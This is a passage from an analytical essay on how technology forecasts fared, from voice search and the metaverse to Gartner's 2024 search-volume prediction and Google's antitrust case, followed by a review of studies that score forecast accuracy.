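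The forecast lost its qualifications as people repeated it. Mary Meeker, the analyst who had underestimated internet use in 1995, included it in her 2016 Internet Trends report. The American Library Association's *Voice Control* cites her for a forecast about half of all web searches, not only those on Baidu, though her figure still included images as well as voice. A tweet dated 3 November 2016, reproduced by the marketing agency Edit, omits images. It reads "50% of all searches will be voice searches by 2020" and credits comScore.

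SISTRIX, a company that sells search marketing software, later traced the citations and found no such figure in comScore's voice study. The search consultant Brodie Clark emailed comScore, which replied that it had not published the prediction. Clark also relays an objection to applying Baidu's numbers elsewhere: Chinese speakers have more reason to use voice because typing Chinese characters is slow.

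The evidence suggests that voice search on Google grew slowly. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2016 that 20% of US queries in its app and on Android phones were spoken, but SISTRIX notes that this included commands such as setting an alarm or calling a friend. Google released no newer figure in the next three and a half years, although it would have had good reason to announce a sharp rise. SISTRIX also surveyed people in Germany, Spain, Britain and the United States, collecting 26,720 answers in December 2017 and 7,620 in November 2019, and found no significant growth in the use of voice search. Such a survey counts people rather than searches, so it would miss a small group who had switched to voice entirely.

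In May 2026 Google wrote on its blog that more than one in six searches in the United States used voice or images. Google's own report, *AI Mode U.S. Insights*, limits that figure to searches in AI Mode, the part of Google search that answers in conversation. Again a qualification was left out, this time within one company. Even in AI Mode, seven years after Ng's target date, voice and images had only about a third of the share he forecast.

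Some analysts doubted the figure while it was still spreading. Forrester's *Voice Search Will Eventually Revolutionize Search Marketing* called voice search "incredibly over-hyped". Speaking a question is quick, but people usually want to look at several results, and many search where they would rather not be overheard.

### Browsing without a screen

In October 2016, Gartner (2016) predicted that 30% of web browsing sessions would take place without a screen by 2020. It pointed to the new Google Home and Amazon Echo speakers, which people could use by voice while driving, cooking or exercising.

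SISTRIX traced the source to a 2014 Google survey about how people used voice search on their phones, which did not report how many people used it. Gartner admitted in its full report that its assumptions were "provocative". Nobody measured the outcome, partly because Gartner had not said whether asking a speaker for the weather counted as a browsing session. But people still spent hours a day on their phones in 2020, and nothing suggests that spoken sessions came near 30%, so a forecast of no change would have been much closer.

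The trade press altered this forecast too. MediaPost's *Gartner Predicts 30% Of Searches Without A Screen In 4 Years* reported a forecast about browsing sessions as one about searches. Gartner also predicted that 100 million consumers would shop in augmented reality by 2020, which CMO's *Gartner’s 10 strategic predictions for 2017….and beyond* reported as virtual reality. Gartner's example was a phone app that showed IKEA furniture in the customer's own room. By that loose test the forecast may well have come true, but it clearly failed if shoppers had to wear headsets.

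CMO also reports that Gartner claimed 78% accuracy for its earlier predictions. The criteria are so loose that this figure mostly reflects how generous the scorer was.

### Bots in place of apps

In spring 2016 Microsoft and Facebook both released tools for building chatbots, and many people in the industry argued that bots would replace apps. Customers would message an airline, for example, instead of installing its app. In October Gartner predicted that 20% of brands would abandon their mobile apps by 2019. In December, Gartner (2016) forecast that virtual assistants would handle 20% of smartphone interactions by 2019. One of its analysts expected assistants to "make many mobile apps fade".

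Gartner illustrated this with Microsoft's assistant, Cortana, which would ask another company's bot to book a hotel from within the calling program Skype. Microsoft has since closed both Skype and the Cortana app, while spending through app stores kept rising. As with the screenless sessions, there was no agreed definition of an interaction, so the exact size of the error is unknown.

The bots of 2016 mostly followed scripts and recognised a narrow range of requests. Typing a sentence to one often took longer than tapping a few buttons, and when the bot misunderstood, the customer had to open the app anyway. Each business also had to connect its booking system to the bot, the same tedious work that had held up the travel agents of the 1990s.

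Assistants that could follow most ordinary requests arrived in late 2022, three years after Gartner's date. In October 2026 Alphabet, Google's parent company, said its Gemini assistant had reached 1 billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). But many of those people used Gemini through an app on their phones, so assistants had become another kind of app and had not replaced the others.

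### Shopping by voice

The consulting firm OC&C forecast in early 2018 that US shoppers would spend $40 billion by voice in 2022, up from $1.8 billion in 2017 (*Voice Shopping to Reach $40 Billion in U.S*, 2018). It also forecast that the share of US homes with a smart speaker would rise from 13% to 55%, and that the British market would grow from $200 million to $5 billion.

The starting figure can be rebuilt from OC&C's other numbers. The United States had about 126 million households in 2017. If 13% of them had a speaker, 36% of those used it to shop, and each shopper spent $300 a year, they spent about $1.8 billion in total. The same calculation for 2022, with about 131 million households and speakers in 55% of them, gives only $7.8 billion. To reach $40 billion, each voice shopper would have had to spend about $1,500 a year. Even if every speaker owner had shopped by voice, each would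 have had to spend about $550.

The rise in speaker ownership, which OC&C presented as the main cause, accounted for less than a fifth of the forecast. The rest depended on people shopping far more with each speaker. The starting point was also doubtful, because other surveys found that far fewer than 36% of owners used their speakers to shop.

Official statistics do not separate voice orders from other online sales, so there is no reliable count for 2022. But voice never became a large part of retailing, and speaker owners mostly asked for music, the weather and timers. In Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Voice commerce to change retail landscape*, OC&C's John Franklin argued that speakers would change shopping just as e-commerce and mobile commerce had. But websites made products easier to compare, as Bakos's model of search costs assumes, while a speaker that reads out one or two options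 makes comparison harder. Voice suits repeat orders of things a household already buys, such as the paper towels that researchers in 1982 expected a home computer to reorder.

### The metaverse

In February 2022 Gartner forecast that by 2026 a quarter of people would spend at least an hour a day in the metaverse for work, shopping, education, socialising or entertainment. Facebook had renamed itself Meta just over three months earlier to show its commitment to the idea.

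A quarter of the world's population is about two billion people, and only a tiny fraction of that number use virtual worlds through a headset every day. Gartner defined the metaverse broadly, as a shared virtual space that people could enter from any device, including a tablet, so a generous reading might include online games such as Roblox and Fortnite. Their players would still fall far short of two billion, and most of them were playing before anyone called the games a metaverse.

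Headsets remained expensive and tiring to wear, and most people found no daily use for one. Meta lost tens of billions of dollars on the project. The forecast rested on the same mistake analysts had made about Windows Phone in 2011, when they treated a large company's announcement as evidence of what customers would want.

### A quarter fewer searches by 2026

In February 2024, Gartner (2024) predicted that "traditional search engine volume" would fall 25% by 2026 as people turned to AI chatbots. The press release gave no starting year, no measure of volume and no definition of "traditional".

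Alan Antin, the analyst behind Gartner's forecast, explained his reasoning to the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in *Will Search Engine Traffic Really Drop 25% by 2026, As Gartner Predicts?* (2024). Gartner relied on an outside estimate of more than 8 billion searches a day. ChatGPT then had about 100 million users, so each would have had to replace 20 searches a day to cut the total by a quarter, or about 2 billion. Antin accepted that this would not happen without new competitors.

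He expected the missing searches to come from companies other than Google that control how people reach the internet. Apple had more than 1.5 billion iPhones in use, he said, and "all it takes is a new rollout". Two billion searches a day would be only about 1.3 per iPhone. But the forecast depended on Apple's decision, and Google was paying Apple $18 billion a year to be the iPhone's default search engine. Kantrowitz asked whether Apple would give up that money. Apple connected its assistant, Siri, to ChatGPT in late 2024, but Google remained the default search engine in the iPhone's browser.

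Others questioned the number at once. *Predicted 25% Drop In Search Volume Remains Unclear*, by the web data company Datos, examined records of the sites people visited in 2023. Google's share of visits to four search and AI sites slipped only from 91.5% to 90.7% during the year, and Datos saw almost no sign that search was heading for a 25% fall. It was right that the fall would not come by the forecast date, but one of its reasons, that most people tried ChatGPT a few times and lost interest, has held up poorly. In an April 2026 survey of 1,004 US consumers, 70% said they used AI tools more than they had a year earlier.

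Datos also warned that search engines would build AI into their own results until AI and search became hard to tell apart. Google did this on a large scale by putting short written answers, called AI Overviews, above many of its results and by launching AI Mode in 2025. A year later, AI Mode had passed 1 billion monthly users.

### What Google reported

Alphabet published its third-quarter 2026 results on 28 October. Pichai said search queries were growing faster than at any time in five years. Search revenue rose 12% to $63.35 billion.

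Investors were still unhappy because growth in search revenue had slowed from 17% in the previous quarter, according to TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10%* (2026). Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, gave several reasons for the slowdown, including exchange rates, changes in advertisers' spending and lower earnings from AI Mode queries than from ordinary searches, though he did not say how much lower. Clicks on adverts rose 8% and the price of a click rose 4%, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*. Together, these increases account for the 12% growth in search revenue.

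Incumbents often hesitate to offer a product that earns less than the old one, but Google offered its users its own conversational search before a rival could take them away. Microsoft had responded to Netscape in a similar way, and both Google and Microsoft had the distribution to reach nearly everyone quickly. Search Engine Journal's Roger Montti (2026), in *Google's Q3 Earnings Call Casts Shadow Over Classic Search*, thinks the call described a future in which the old list of links could become marginal. If so, Gartner may have been right that AI answers would displace ordinary searching but wrong about who would provide them.

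### The 29% that was not a fall

In July 2026 PPC Land reported that search volume had fallen 29% in a year and that Gartner's forecast had "already been surpassed". The 29% figure came from the marketing agency Fractl, which used estimates from the software company Semrush for 1,010,848 search phrases. Each phrase had at least 10,000 searches a month, and together they drew 35.4 billion.

Fractl found that 285,489 of the phrases were in decline. They accounted for 10.29 billion searches a month, or 29% of the total. The 29% does not measure how much searches for those phrases had fallen. If a shop's declining products make up 29% of its sales, and sales of each have fallen by a tenth, the shop has lost about 3% of its total sales.

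Another 140,835 phrases were growing, and they accounted for 10.31 billion searches a month. Fractl subtracted the declining phrases' searches from the growing phrases' searches, got an increase of 16.8 million and called total demand "essentially flat". That is plausible, but the subtraction does not prove it, because it compares the two groups' total searches, not how many searches each group gained or lost. The figures do rule out anything like Gartner's forecast. For the whole set to fall by 25%, the declining phrases would have had to lose more than half of their searches even if the growing ones had gained nothing.

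The study also leaves out rare phrases. People tend to ask chatbots long and unusual questions, so Fractl's data may not include some of the largest losses. It may also not include some of the gains, since Google says the average AI Mode query is three times as long as a traditional one.

Fractl's consumer survey, the source of the 70% figure above, suggests that most people added AI to their traditional searching, since only 17% said they used traditional search less. When researching a purchase, 47% of respondents started with a search engine and 13% with a chatbot. Comparison searches, such as "best running shoes for flat feet", fell 36% in Fractl's data, against 19% for general informational searches. Comparing products was also BargainFinder's job in 1995.

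### What counts as traditional search

Google does not publish its total number of queries, as Gadget Hacks points out, and what counts as a query has changed with the product. A photograph submitted with a question now counts as one, and so, presumably, does each follow-up question in AI Mode. Faster growth in queries therefore does not necessarily mean that people are looking for more things.

An invented example shows how much the definition matters. In 2024 a group of people makes 100 searches, and in 2026 the same people enter 130 queries into Google. Of these, 55 go to AI Mode, 45 bring up an ordinary results page with an AI Overview at the top, and 30 bring up only links.

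| What counts as traditional search | 2024 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every query on Google | 100 | 130 | +30% |
| Every query except those in AI Mode | 100 | 75 | −25% |
| Only queries that bring up links alone | 100 | 30 | −70% |

Schindler said that most AI Mode queries were additional to the searches people already made. That is true in the example, where 30 of the 55 are additional, but searches outside AI Mode still fall by the 25% that Gartner forecast. Google's report of its fastest query growth in five years and Gartner's forecast under the second definition could therefore both be true, but only Google has the data to check.

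Gartner's wording fits the first definition better. In its press release, Gartner contrasted search engines with "AI chatbots and other virtual agents" and warned that search marketing would lose share to them. Google is still a search engine when it adds a written answer. Google was already testing such answers when Gartner made the forecast, so Gartner could easily have excluded them if it had meant to. By this definition the forecast was wrong, and a forecast of no change would have been more accurate, however fast Google's queries grew.

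Gartner seems to have changed its view. In January 2026 it published a survey of 377 US consumers, only about a third of whom thought chatbots were as effective as search engines for learning something new (Gartner, 2026). Gartner concluded that AI tools were "far from replacing traditional channels". The release did not mention the 2024 forecast.

### Publishers' traffic

Websites that depend on search did lose much of their traffic. PPC Land cites data from Chartbeat, which measures traffic for publishers, showing that sites with 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day lost 60% of their search traffic over two years. ChatGPT did not make up the loss, since it supplied less than 1% of publishers' page views.

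Traffic to a site can collapse while searching grows if the share of searches that end in a click falls fast enough. Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, found that on informational searches where an AI Overview appeared, clicks on the ordinary results fell from about 18 per 1,000 searches to about 6. Even if the number of searches had risen by 10%, visits would have dropped by more than 60%. Clicks on adverts fell by about two-thirds on the same searches, yet Google's advert clicks rose overall, which suggests that the losses were mostly on questions that an AI answer can settle completely. Some of the publishers' losses may also have had other causes, such as changes in how Google ranks sites.

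An earlier Gartner forecast drew less attention. In Search Engine Land's *Will traffic from search engines fall 25% by 2026?*, Danny Goodwin recalls that Gartner had predicted that visits to websites from unpaid search results would fall by 50% or more by 2028. The forecast was based partly on a survey of 299 consumers, which is thin evidence. Small publishers saw a fall of that size about two years early, but Chartbeat's 60% figure covers only small sites, so it does not show that the forecast has come true for the whole web.

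Goodwin's and Kantrowitz's headlines refer to traffic, although Gartner's 2024 forecast was about volume. The voice forecast became less accurate with each retelling as it lost its qualifications, but this misquotation was closer to what happened than Gartner's original forecast. Goodwin also observed that people seldom call out analyst firms for their mistakes, because they "rarely go back and check".

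### A judge's forecast about AI

AI rivals also affected what a court did about Google's search monopoly. Judge Amit Mehta, who had ruled against Google in 2024, wrote in his remedies opinion of 2 September 2025 that "the emergence of GenAI changed the course of this case," as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Google Saved From Breakup in Antitrust Case by AI Threat* (2025). When the government sued in 2020, modern chatbots had hardly reached the market. According to Tech Policy Press, no witness at the first trial testified that they posed a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing described them as an emerging competitor.

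He thought AI companies "may yet prove to be game changers" for search, which was a reason to hold back and let the market work. But he also thought Google might use its position in search to dominate AI, so he barred exclusive contracts for its Gemini app as well as for its search engine.

Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or Android, and he let it keep paying to be the default search engine. He ordered it to share some of its search data with qualified competitors. The law firm Hughes Hubbard notes that he also refused the sales because they went beyond the distribution contracts he had found illegal, so the AI forecast was not his only reason. Without the forecast, he might have been stricter about the payments.

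Mehta wrote that the case required him to "gaze into a crystal ball", which he said was not a judge's strength. *US judge bets AI arms race will displace Google search monopoly* (Vasant, 2025) reports that he also expected AI to change search fundamentally "someday", "but not anytime soon". Because he gave no date, that forecast cannot be proved wrong, but he promised to revisit the remedies if competition did not recover, a safeguard the FTC lacked when it closed its search inquiry in 2013. The final judgment, issued on 5 December 2025, runs for six years, according to the law site Mondaq.

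A year is too short to judge him, but so far Google has gained at least as much from AI as its rivals have. Its queries are growing at their fastest rate in five years, and Gemini has 1 billion users. Google still pays Apple and others for default placement, which makes it harder for an AI company to become the default on phones.

Both sides appealed. Forrester had thought an appeals court unlikely to reopen the remedies, and concluded in *The Remedy That Wasn’t* that the Department of Justice "must settle for defeat". But in July 2026 the government's lawyers asked the appeals court in Washington to uphold the finding of monopoly and reverse the decision that let Google go on sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). State governments asked for a ban on payments for default placement. They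 argued, in a filing quoted by Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, that without a ban Google would be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct".

Google wants the appeals court to throw out the verdict, arguing that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The Department of Justice and Google jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The two sides are still arguing before Mehta about how to carry out the remedies he ordered, and Google says the enforcers are demanding more than he ordered.

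## Forecasting errors that recur, and what large samples show

Some researchers have scored every forecast on a list instead of picking individual ones. The scores range from below 10% for some famous futurists to 89% for a set of military forecasts. Much of that gap comes from differences in the scoring rules.

### Strict rules and lenient ones

*The Year 2000* (1967), by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, listed 100 innovations, and by Krugman's count about a third had arrived by 1998. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, found that fewer than half had been good and timely. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, explains Albright's method. Eight experts rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"), and a forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or better. About 45% met that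 standard. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business, and human hibernation was rated worst.

Kahn and Wiener expected to score far higher than 45%, since they wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates. They also gave a separate list of 25 "less likely" innovations odds of one in six to five in six, so they must have put the first 100 above 83%. Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident. But nobody in 1967 asked other experts to rate the same list, so he could not say whether 45% was a good score.

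Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, working for the US Department of Defense, tested the timing of about 300 forecasts in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013). They counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast for 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, report that 38% to 39% of forecasts of up to ten years succeeded, compared with 14% of longer ones. Carie Mullins, a member of the team, extended the work in a 2012 report. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), Mullins found that a forecast's method and time horizon mattered more than most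 of its other features.

Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018) then applied the 30% rule to forecasts of ten years or more on population, energy and the economy as well as technology. The forecasts came from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. Of the 435 forecasts the researchers could check, 152 (35%) succeeded. Mullins estimated that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time. Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, says in Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* that he does not find this baseline convincing.

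Mullins also concluded that long-range forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. That conclusion rests on only 236 of the 423 forecasts in the statistical analysis, because the rest had no fulfilment date to compare with the forecast. Most of the other 187 events had presumably not happened. If those forecasts count as too early, these forecasters expected events too soon much more often than too late.

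Kott and Perconti got far higher scores with a looser rule. They collected 81 forecasts about military technology in 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged the forecasts and could give partial credit. The average score was 0.76. They rated 81% of the forecasts at least half true, and 89% as at least pointing towards a promising line of research. A forecast counted as entirely true if a working system had passed its tests, gone on sale or entered experimental use anywhere in the world. Kott and Perconti did not require wide adoption because it depends on markets and competitors as well as on technology, but forecasters of platform shifts have to predict adoption. Kott and Perconti also warn that they did not count technologies that arrived without anybody in the sample forecasting them.

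Lenient scoring can make forecasts look much more accurate, as a count of smart-home predictions shows. The insurance company Legal & General sorted 150 predictions from the previous three decades into "not possible", "not widespread" and "now widespread". Rowe (2019), in *Study*, reports that 73% had become reality "in some form or another". Of those, 64% did so in the predicted period, so only about 47% of all the predictions were both right and on time. The smart home was not widespread when Rowe wrote, and the company counted voice assistants as a success because 52% of their owners found them as useful as they had hoped. The smartphone was not among the 150 predictions.

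Jeffrey Funk's *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (2017) judged forecasts by commercial success. It examined 40 "breakthrough technologies" that MIT's magazine Technology Review named between 2001 and 2005 and said would soon have a profound effect on the economy. Only four had passed $10 billion in sales by about 2015. The magazine had missed eight others that also passed that mark, including smartphones, cloud computing and social networks. Funk found these eight by searching the business press for technologies that had already succeeded, so they are not a fair sample. The result also depends on the cut-off date. Natural language processing, on the magazine's 2001 list, fell short of $10 billion by Funk's count, but it led to the chatbots that more than a billion people now use.

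Dan Luu, a software engineer, graded the predictions of people from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. He put the inventor Ray Kurzweil's accuracy at 7% after checking the list of predictions behind a widely repeated claim of 86%. He gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. *The track record of futurists seems fine* gives a much more favorable assessment of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein.

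| Scored by | Forecasts | Test of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations, forecast in 1967 for 2000 | Good average rating from eight experts | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 on technology | Happened within 30% of the forecast period | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435 of ten years or more | The same | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies for 2020 | A working system exists, with partial credit | 76% |
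| Legal & General, reported by Rowe | 150 on the smart home | Exists in some form | 73% |
| Funk | 40 "breakthrough technologies" | Sales above $10 billion | 10% |
| Luu | Kurzweil's predictions on Wikipedia | Luu's own judgement | 7% |

Elon University and Pew looked back at their own surveys without scoring them. *Digital Life 2020* (Rainie, Anderson and Vogels, 2020) reviewed twelve surveys of internet experts from 2005 to 2011. Rainie called most of the forecasts for 2020 "striking in their accuracy", but that seems generous after a rough check of the majority views listed in their news release. Most experts correctly doubted that the internet would make people much more tolerant or that English would displace other languages online. In both cases they had rejected a dramatic change. They did much worse when they expected one. For example, 72% thought the internet would make governments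 and businesses significantly more responsive, 51% thought technology firms would protect users from government interference, and at least 56% expected mobile access for anyone, anywhere, at extremely low cost. In one of the same surveys, 59% chose the web over apps.

### Topic, horizon and method

Forecasts about information technology have usually done better than forecasts about other subjects. Albright's panel judged about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication correct, but fewer than half in the other fields. Kott and Perconti found average accuracy scores of 0.87 for information technologies and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and other physical technologies. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots did better, though they could not explain why. Of the nine features they tested, only method and time horizon had a statistically significant effect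 on accuracy. Albright argues that forecasters could rely on a trend, because computers were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967.

These scores mostly measure whether forecasters were right that a machine would exist, so they offer limited encouragement to anyone forecasting platform shifts, even though those shifts all involve information technology. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that Americans' predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than their predictions about the technology itself. In Mullins's sample, 18% of forecasts about the economy succeeded, compared with 37% of those about technology. A forecast of which firm will lead a market resembles the economic forecasts more than the technological ones. The videotex researchers of 1982, for example, foresaw home shopping and banking by computer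 but not who would supply them.

The evidence conflicts on whether longer-range forecasts are less accurate. Fye and colleagues found a success rate of 14% beyond ten years, which suggests a steep decline. Mullins, using the same rule, found success rates of 34% at ten years, 33% at eleven to twenty and 36% beyond twenty. However, the rule allows a thirty-year forecast to miss by nine years in either direction and a ten-year forecast by only three, which could hide a decline. A short horizon doesn't guarantee accuracy, since Forrester's three-year forecast of online sales was much worse than its five-year one.

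Methods that extend measured trends usually beat expert opinion. In Mullins's sample, 48% of forecasts from quantitative trends succeeded, compared with 16% of those from expert panels. However, all but one of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single study that the RAND Corporation published in 1964, so the 16% mostly reflects that study. More usefully, Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

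In the best recent test, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 subject experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong forecasting records) in 2022 about AI, climate technology and other topics. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. The experts and superforecasters did about equally well, and both easily beat members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat either a forecast of no change or a simple extension of the trend. The median of the group's forecasts was much more accurate, but still did not clearly beat extending the trend.

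More information does not necessarily make forecasts more accurate. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) describes a test of forecasts for 2005 to 2023 that were initially based on four measures of past technical progress. Adding twenty indicators about the products on the market made the forecasts less accurate in most of the 19 years.

Extrapolating trends also has limits. Luu blames Kurzweil's low score on his assumption that almost everything would grow exponentially. In 2001, Kurzweil predicted that within a decade, life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. He put the annual gain at the time at "almost a half a year", but the actual US figure was about 0.2 years.

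### The earlier cases side by side

The individual cases are still the best evidence about who wins a market, because large samples provide little information on it. This table compares the main forecasts from each shift with what happened.

| Shift | Leading firms | Timing | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home information services, 1980s | Newspapers would decline. They did, at least fifteen years later. | 40% of US homes by 2000. The services closed, but 41.5% of homes had the internet. | No clear forecast |
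| The web, 1990s | The browser would make Windows unimportant. Windows still dominated PCs in 2000. | 152 to 200 million users by 2000. There were 361 million. | No clear forecast |
| Online shopping | Middlemen would lose their role. Many travel agents did, but Amazon grew. | Forrester's 1998 and 2000 forecasts for 2003 were 13% and 61% too high. | Many sellers at similar prices. A few large sellers grew. |
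| Shopping agents, 1990s | Price would be the only difference between shops. This came close to true in a few markets. | Capable agents by about 2000. Chatbots that follow most requests came in late 2022. | Nearly perfect markets. Comparison sites sold their top places to shops. |
| Search | Google would lose share after 2004. It gained. | Mobile search would stay too small to matter. It reached about 62% of searches by 2021. | Rivals would keep 30%. They had about 11% in 2020. |
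| Smartphones | Symbian would still lead in 2014 with 30%. It had 0.5% at most. | Android would pass Symbian after 2014. It did so in late 2010. | About four systems would share the market. Two had 96%. |
| Apps | The open web would stay ahead. The result depends on the measure. | Spending of $101 billion in 2020. It was $143 billion. | A gold rush for small developers. Apple and Google controlled the stores. |
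| Voice, chatbots and headsets | Assistants would push out apps. App spending rose. | Dates from 2019 to 2026. Forecasters missed nearly all of them. | No clear forecast |
| AI search | Search engines would lose a quarter of their volume. Google's queries grew. | By 2026. AI answers did spread by then, largely inside Google. | AI firms may challenge Google. It is too early to judge. |

#### The leader's share

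Assuming that the market leader will keep its share is not a general error among expert forecasters. Gartner and IDC made this mistake badly with Symbian, and few people in 1999 expected Yahoo to lose its place as the top search engine. But forecasters wrongly expected leaders to decline at least as often. They expected Windows to lose its importance in the 1990s, Google to lose share after 2004, and Google to lose searches after 2024. In all three cases, a forecast of no change was better.

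Forecasters who expected a market leader to fall tended to overlook how it would respond. Microsoft gave away a browser, and Google put its own shopping results and later its own AI answers on its main page. Both companies already controlled how most people reached the new product. Nokia responded by adopting Windows Phone, but its customers could easily buy another maker's phone, and the analysts who trusted its response were wrong. With so few cases, this difference is only a plausible explanation for why Nokia's response failed.

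#### The right direction with the wrong date

Wrong timing is the most common error in the table. Forecasters were too early about online retailing in the 1980s, shopping agents and the decline of newspapers. They were too late about internet users, Android, mobile search and app downloads.

Forecasts that put adoption too early mostly concerned services that still depended on other people. Videotex needed many more publishers and cheaper connections, and the agents of the 1990s needed shops to label their products in a common way. Forecasts that put adoption too late mostly concerned products that were already selling fast, and analysts assumed their growth would soon slow. Forrester is the clearest counterexample, because in 2000 it also expected growth in online sales to slow, but growth slowed even more than it forecast.

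Errors in the 2022 tournament, which is separate from these cases, fit the same pattern. Participants underestimated AI, which was already improving quickly. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% chance to the results that AI systems achieved on four tests, and subject experts had given 24.6%. Participants also overestimated two climate technologies that had yet to become cheap or widespread. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

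#### New products that added to the old

Forecasters repeatedly assumed that a new way of doing something would replace the old one. Online shopping grew, but physical shops kept most US retail spending. People used apps as well as the web, and most people who took up AI tools kept using search engines. Chatbots and smart speakers did not replace apps.

The smartphone is the main counterexample, since Android phones and iPhones all but wiped out Symbian and BlackBerry. Most people carry one phone, so a new one replaces the old. By contrast, people can use a browser and an app on the same device at no extra cost. High-street travel agents lost their customers for a similar reason to Symbian and BlackBerry, because people book each flight only once, and an online booking replaces one made through an agent.

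Forecasters also tended to put new services on old devices. The smart-home list includes predictions from the early 1990s that people would shop and follow interactive news through their televisions, as the videotex planners had expected a decade earlier. People now do both on their phones.

#### Small sellers and missing middlemen

In the 1990s, writers on online markets expected low entry costs to favour small firms, as did developers when Apple's app store opened. In 1998, Dixon similarly predicted that family businesses and other firms with 20 or fewer people would create most new wealth, a forecast Luu counts as a miss.

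Forecasters wrongly treated the cost of entering a market as the only obstacle. If a store has 100 apps and a customer looks at ten at random, each app has a one in ten chance of being seen. With a million apps, the chance falls to one in 100,000, and success depends almost entirely on who ranks the list. Cheaper entry therefore raises the value of firms that sort, recommend or deliver products. This is also why middlemen did not vanish from online shopping, contrary to forecasts, and why app developers could not easily leave the stores.

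There are counterexamples to both. Google's free software helped many small firms make phones, and no maker had more than a quarter of smartphone sales in 2014. High-street travel agents did decline. Some forecasters also avoided the mistake. In 1998 Bakos predicted new online middlemen and warned that one or a few firms might dominate.

#### Who would pay

Early in a technology shift, forecasters can usually see what people will do with a product, but not who will pay for it. Portals sold banner adverts and treated search as a minor feature until search advert auctions made it the better business. Ballmer compared the iPhone's price with that of other phones before Apple found a way to spread it over monthly bills. Few people in 2008 expected most app revenue to come from purchases inside free apps. Comparison sites began as a service for shoppers and later made money by charging shops.

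Understanding the business model did not guarantee an accurate number. The Institute for the Future understood in 1982 that videotex depended on advertising, and Gartner's Dulaney understood that Android would spread through many manufacturers, but both forecasts were far off. Gartner's 2009 forecast of app revenue was close only because two errors cancelled out. Still, a forecaster who is wrong about who will pay will usually also misjudge the price, and therefore how many people will use the product.

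#### Shifts that did not come

Voice search, browsing without screens, chatbots in place of apps, the metaverse and the agent economy of the 1990s all missed their forecast dates. Forecasters tended to treat a large company's launch or a laboratory demonstration as evidence that customers wanted the product. A launch can be good evidence, as with the iPhone in 2007, but it needs support from what people do afterwards. Experts who expected in 2008 that phones would become the main way of getting online could already see billions of phones in use.

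A late shift is hard to tell from one that will never come. In 2010, the 1990s forecast that people would use shopping agents looked wrong. Today it looks more like the forecast was right but its date was more than twenty years too early.

### Would anyone have known at the time?

People who know how events turned out tend to notice the clues that pointed to that outcome and forget the ones that pointed elsewhere. This hindsight bias is a strong objection to any list of errors drawn from cases whose outcomes are known, because what explains a failed forecast afterwards may have been impossible to see beforehand.

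Some of the mistakes were visible when the forecasts came out. Readers could have questioned OC&C's forecast for voice shopping and Gartner's 2024 forecast for search by doing simple arithmetic on the firms' own figures. The FTC's economists knew that mobile search was growing rapidly but gave this little weight.

In other cases, the mistake is clear only in hindsight. Extending the trend would have worked well for Android in 2010 and very badly for online sales in 2000, and nothing known at the time showed clearly which trend would change. The fact that somebody disagreed with a bad forecast also proves little, because somebody nearly always does.

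Errors that run in both directions are also hard to use. Predicted dates are often wrong, but some are too early and others too late, so a forecaster who knows this still can't tell which way to adjust. The errors about replacement, small sellers and middlemen are more useful because they nearly always ran one way, so a forecaster could have discounted such claims in advance without knowing how any particular shift would end.

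### What forecasters gain from being wrong

Muehlhauser found that even the most prominent long-range studies had no apparent plan to score their forecasts, and that nobody connected with them seems to have done so later. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) describes a more recent example. A group of researchers published a list of ten research communities that they expected to grow exceptionally after 2018 and said they would score it once data through 2021 were available, but the score could not be found.

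When forecasters do check their predictions, they often score themselves. The futurist blog Hinesight reports that its writer and some colleagues scored about 67%, and that Kurzweil claimed to be exactly right 78% of the time and wrong only 3% of the time. Rainie and Anderson judged experts their own organisations had recruited. All of these scores are well above the one Albright's independent panel gave Kahn and Wiener, though self-scoring does not prove dishonesty.

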